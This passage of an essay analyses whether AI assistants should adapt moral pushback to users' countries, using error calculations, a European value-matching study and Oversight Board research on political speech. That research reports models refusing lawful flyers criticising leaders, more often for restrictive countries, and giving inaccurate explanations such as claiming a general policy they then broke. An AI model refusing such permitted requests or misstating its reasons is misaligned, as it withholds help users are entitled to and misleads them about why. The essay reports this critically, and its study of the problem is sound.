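In the sister's case, reasonable people could defend any of the replies, but country-based rules can produce strange results. Suppose the user has moved to Stockholm while the sister and their parents still live in Lagos. When the user asks for help persuading her to stay, the assistant gives the Swedish reply and argues for her freedom. When the sister asks how to tell her family she is leaving, it gives the Nigerian reply and reminds her of her duty to her parents. The assistant has argued against both of them, and would have supported both if they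 had swapped cities.

A variant of the last design lets local organisations do some of the adapting. Businesses that build products on Claude can adjust its behaviour within limits set by Anthropic, and users can adjust it further within limits set by the business. Askell and colleagues would let a business tell Claude not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, so a Nigerian church could presumably offer a family advice service that avoids the subject of divorce. The advantage over having an AI company guess at Nigerian values is that people would have chosen the church's service. But users may not be able to see a business's instructions, so a wife using the service might never learn that it had left out divorce as an option.

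### How much better a country's average would fit

A policy that follows each country's average opinion may sound much more responsive than one that follows a single worldwide average. Whether it is depends on how much people's preferences vary between countries. Suppose *x* is the amount of pushback a person wants. Then:

*x = μ + c + e*

Here, *μ* is the worldwide average, *c* is how far the average in the person's country is from *μ*, and *e* is how far the person is from their country's average. As in the survey of government nudges, the country's share, *s*, is the part of total variation that lies between countries.

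If a company gives everyone the worldwide average, its mean squared error is the total variance, which can be set at 1. Giving each country its own average removes *c* and leaves an error of 1 − *s*. If *s* is 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.9, and most of the disagreement remains. The square root of the error better reflects how far off a typical reply would be, and it falls by only about 5%.

Nobody has measured *s* for pushback, but researchers have studied it for related attitudes. The psychologists Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them (reported in Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026, *People Are Not Just Their Countries*). For nudges, the country's share was at most about 12%. If pushback were similar, country averages would leave an error of at least about 0.88.

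Akaliyski and colleagues gave nations more weight, arguing in 2021 that they are powerful cultural units with a stronger effect on values than demographic differences within countries or religions that span them. This could be true even if Fischer and Schwartz are also right, because a company may learn more about what someone wants from their country than from any other single fact, but still learn little.

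The calculation also overstates the gain from using country averages, because it assumes that the company knows them exactly. If the company estimates a country's average from a random sample of *n* people, it adds an error of about (1 − *s*)/*n*. With *s* at 0.1, a sample of nine people adds 0.1, which cancels the gain. A larger sample reduces this error but doesn't remove bias. If a country's online panel is wealthier and more urban than the country's population, and this shifts the estimated average by 0.32 standard deviations, the gain disappears however many people answer.

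User settings could do as well without any information about countries. Suppose a share *f* of users set their own level accurately, everyone else gets the worldwide average, and those who use the setting have typical preferences. The error is then 1 − *f*, so a setting used by one user in ten reduces error as much as perfect country averages do when *s* is 0.1. The reduction would probably be larger, because people with unusual preferences have the most reason to use the setting.

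### Groups within European countries

Wightman and colleagues studied how closely AI models' stated values match those of different people in the same country. They used answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, collected in 2023 and 2024, to questions on subjects such as gay rights, obedience, income differences and climate change. They put the same questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, 20 times each in English, and took each model's most common answer. For each question, the match between a person and a model was:

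*match = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers*

If a person answers 2 on a five-point scale and a model answers 4, the match is 0.6. The researchers averaged this over the questions that all ten models answered.

Swedes matched the models best and Bulgarians worst. The difference, about 0.09, was larger than that between any two groups defined by a single social characteristic. But there were also clear differences between such groups. Protestants matched the models better than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians did, by about 0.05, and people who felt financially comfortable matched them better than people who were struggling, by about 0.04. More educated people also matched them better.

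Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in how closely people matched Mistral's large model, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. Adding 15 social characteristics, including education, income and religion, raised these figures to between 27.8% and 42.8%. So for every model, more than half of the variation was among people from the same country with similar backgrounds, or came from differences that the researchers' method couldn't capture.

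When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the data to give every country a similar social mix, the differences between countries hardly shrank, so they weren't simply due to some countries having more graduates or more religious people. A company that ignored countries altogether would therefore also miss something.

How much country mattered also depended on the questions. For most of the models, country explained much less on a set of 21 questions that measure general values by asking people how similar they are to described individuals. Countries seem to differ more over particular issues than over broad values. People in Sweden and Bulgaria might therefore react very differently to an assistant's view on adoption by gay couples, but more similarly to a remark about the importance of helping others.

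These percentages can't simply replace *s* in the earlier calculation, because they describe how well people match a model, not what people believe. Someone well to the left of a model on income differences gets the same score on that question as someone equally far to its right. The match also doesn't show whether people want an assistant to challenge them. And Europe is only one region, so country might explain more in a worldwide study.

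But a policy designed for the average Swede or German could fail Muslims, who had the lowest average match of any social group in the study. A Muslim family in Malmö might find replies designed for the average Swede more foreign than their neighbours do, even if the company presents those replies as local.

### Harm that an average hides

Mean squared error measures how far replies are from what users want, and it puts a slightly annoying question and a ruined life on the same scale. It also leaves out anyone who isn't using the assistant, such as the sister or the women the manager wouldn't hire.

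Suppose a country-based policy lowers the average error per conversation from 1 to 0.9, but in one conversation out of 5,000 it helps a father write an ultimatum to his gay son, who then has nowhere to live. If that harm counts as much as 1,000 units of ordinary error, it adds 0.2 to the average, twice what the policy gained. The figure of 1,000 is a moral judgement, and someone could reasonably choose 100 or 100,000. Leaving the harm to the son out of the calculation is also a moral judgement, because it gives that harm a weight of zero.

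The risk of rare but severe harm is also a reason not to give every user the same reply. An assistant that encouraged every gay teenager to be open with their parents would please many users and put a few in serious danger. To protect those few, it has to ask about their circumstances or know something about local risks. The argument therefore supports protecting people in every country who could suffer serious harm, but it doesn't support giving them all the same advice.

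### Guessing where someone comes from

Even a company that knew the right policy for each country would have trouble telling which one to apply to a given user. Language doesn't always identify the country, since people in Brazil, Portugal, Angola and Mozambique all write in Portuguese. An internet address shows roughly where a device is, unless the user hides it, but not where the user grew up or which community they belong to.

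Wrong guesses can leave people worse off than a single policy would. With *s* at 0.1, a user who gets their own country's average faces an expected error of 0.9. A user who gets the average of some other, randomly chosen country faces an error of 1.1, because the differences between both countries and the worldwide average now count against them. Under the worldwide average, the same user's error would have been 1. If the company misreads a share *m* of its users, the overall error is:

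*0.9 + 0.2 × m*

The policy still beats the worldwide average until it guesses wrong about half of all users. But most of the wrong guesses would be about migrants and minorities, so the policy could look successful overall while making things worse for them. A migrant's views may also fall between those of two countries, so guessing either country would be wrong.

Guessing someone's values from their name or nationality is also stereotyping, even when the guess is more often right than wrong. An assistant that assumed every Nigerian parent puts obedience first would often be wrong, since 42% of Nigerians in the World Values Survey didn't list it among the most important qualities in a child. The mistake is also hard to notice, because a Nigerian mother who gets advice about discipline can't know that a Swedish mother got advice about independence. Models can also rely on outdated stereotypes,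 as they may with Japan.

An assistant could guess a user's culture even if nobody told it to. Anthropic suggests that Claude's values may shift with signs of a user's age, profession or region, including subtle ones like tone and style. A company that wants to avoid such guessing would have to test for it, for example by changing only the name at the end of a message and comparing the replies.

An assistant should usually rely on what users say about themselves. It learns much more from a user who says "In our family, we decide these things together" than from a Nigerian internet address. OpenAI's new guidance seems to support this, because it lets a model learn from earlier conversations but, in Mowshowitz's summary, warns it not to overgeneralise from them. An assistant shouldn't assume that a user who once asked for a Bible verse wants religious advice on every later question.

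### Criticism of those in power

A company that adapts its AI assistant to a country may end up adapting it to the wishes of that country's rulers. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found signs of this in ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked the models to write flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. The first group included Chile, Japan and the United States, and the second included China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026).

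These refusals count as value pushback because a user who asks for a protest flyer is expressing a political value, and the assistant declines to help. The models often gave poor reasons for refusing. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing Thai laws against insulting the monarchy. Some models claimed to have a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable, so users can't tell whether a refusal results from a law, a company rule or an accident of training.

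The researchers also asked for opinions about supporting or protesting against governments. When the models gave one, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, usually citing legal and physical danger. That warning could be useful to someone in Riyadh. But the researchers sent every request from an Australian internet address, and a user in Australia could hand out the flyer without breaking Saudi law.

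The study therefore shows that restrictive governments' rules may affect what people elsewhere, such as a Thai student in Brisbane, can get from an assistant. It doesn't show that models adapt to users who live under those governments. The Oversight Board used a small number of prompts and could not determine the cause, which might be biased training text, the models' safety training, deliberate restrictions or some combination.

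A chatbot's answers in a particular language can also reflect the views of governments. ABC News describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but models learn from text that governments have shaped. A company that tried to match opinion in Chinese-language text might partly be matching what censors had left online.

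Neither study tested a country-based policy, but both give reasons to fear one. The companies ended up protecting the Thai king from Australian users, presumably without intending to. If a company kept separate moral settings for each country, a government would know exactly what to ask it to change, and might describe the change as respect for local values. The company would also have a reason to agree, since it would want to keep operating there. One goal in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm.

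The Oversight Board recommends that companies publish government requests that affect their models. It also recommends telling users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced a reply, and naming the country and the restriction. This kind of disclosure would also help with other kinds of pushback. Users can tell whom they disagree with if the assistant says "Our company's rules don't allow this" instead of "This would be inappropriate".

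### Whose morals a worldwide policy spreads

Worldwide rules can also serve the powerful, in this case the companies that write them. Most major models already lean towards individualism. If a few American companies decide what counts as a reasonable objection, people everywhere will hear the morals of one society, or of one profession within it. This can happen without anyone intending it, as could the refusals to criticise restrictive governments.

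The Oversight Board uses international human rights law as the common standard. Under the UN's guiding principles for business, companies should look for ways to honour recognised rights even when local requirements conflict with them. This standard works fairly well for protest flyers, because the UN's Human Rights Committee considers laws that punish criticism of a government incompatible with the right to free expression. It should also work for the manager, since equal treatment of women at work is a widely recognised right.

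But human rights law doesn't settle whether the sister should take the job. It protects her from being locked in her room, but not from receiving a sad letter. Public reason doesn't settle the question either, because people who agree that nobody may force her to stay can still disagree about whether she ought to. A company that cites human rights to justify telling users "It's her life" is claiming more support than those rights provide.

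Even the rule that an assistant should leave decisions to the user isn't neutral. Anthropic's constitution protects choices within a user's "own life and purview", but societies disagree about what falls within it. For example, a user might think the family should decide together who looks after the parents, while the user's sister thinks decisions about her career are hers alone. The assistant has to favour one of these views, or at least avoid assuming either. People who see unrequested advice as a kindness may also find moralising less disrespectful than Anthropic does.

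Every policy makes such assumptions, even a policy of saying nothing, but some assume less than others. An assistant that argues for the sister's freedom assumes that personal choice comes first, while one that asks what she wants assumes only that her wishes matter, which most people who put family duty first could also accept. Those who think her wishes are irrelevant would still object. A company should be willing to disagree with them, because otherwise its assistant would treat her as a means to other people's plans.

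This supports a worldwide policy that is the same for everyone in three respects. The assistant would refuse to help with serious wrongs against other people, including discrimination and deceiving the sister about her parents' health. It would say when it was refusing and whose rule it was following. It would leave lawful decisions about users' own lives to them. The company would vary the wording and practical advice by place, and users would choose how much the assistant questions them for their own good.

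The default level of questioning is the hardest part of the policy to justify, because many users will never change it. One reason to start with a brief question rather than silence is that a user who finds "What does your sister want?" irritating can ignore it or turn such questions off, but can't know what they missed if the assistant never asks. This doesn't justify a second or third question, since by then the user has had the chance to think about the first.

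People outside the companies also need a way to change the rules. OpenAI has asked the public where it disagrees with the balance in the new Model Spec, which is a start. But most responses to a long policy document will come from people who know about it, have time to read it and feel entitled to criticise it. A company that wants its limits to reflect more than American opinion would have to seek out people such as the sister in Lagos, and publish which of their objections it accepted and why it rejected the rest.
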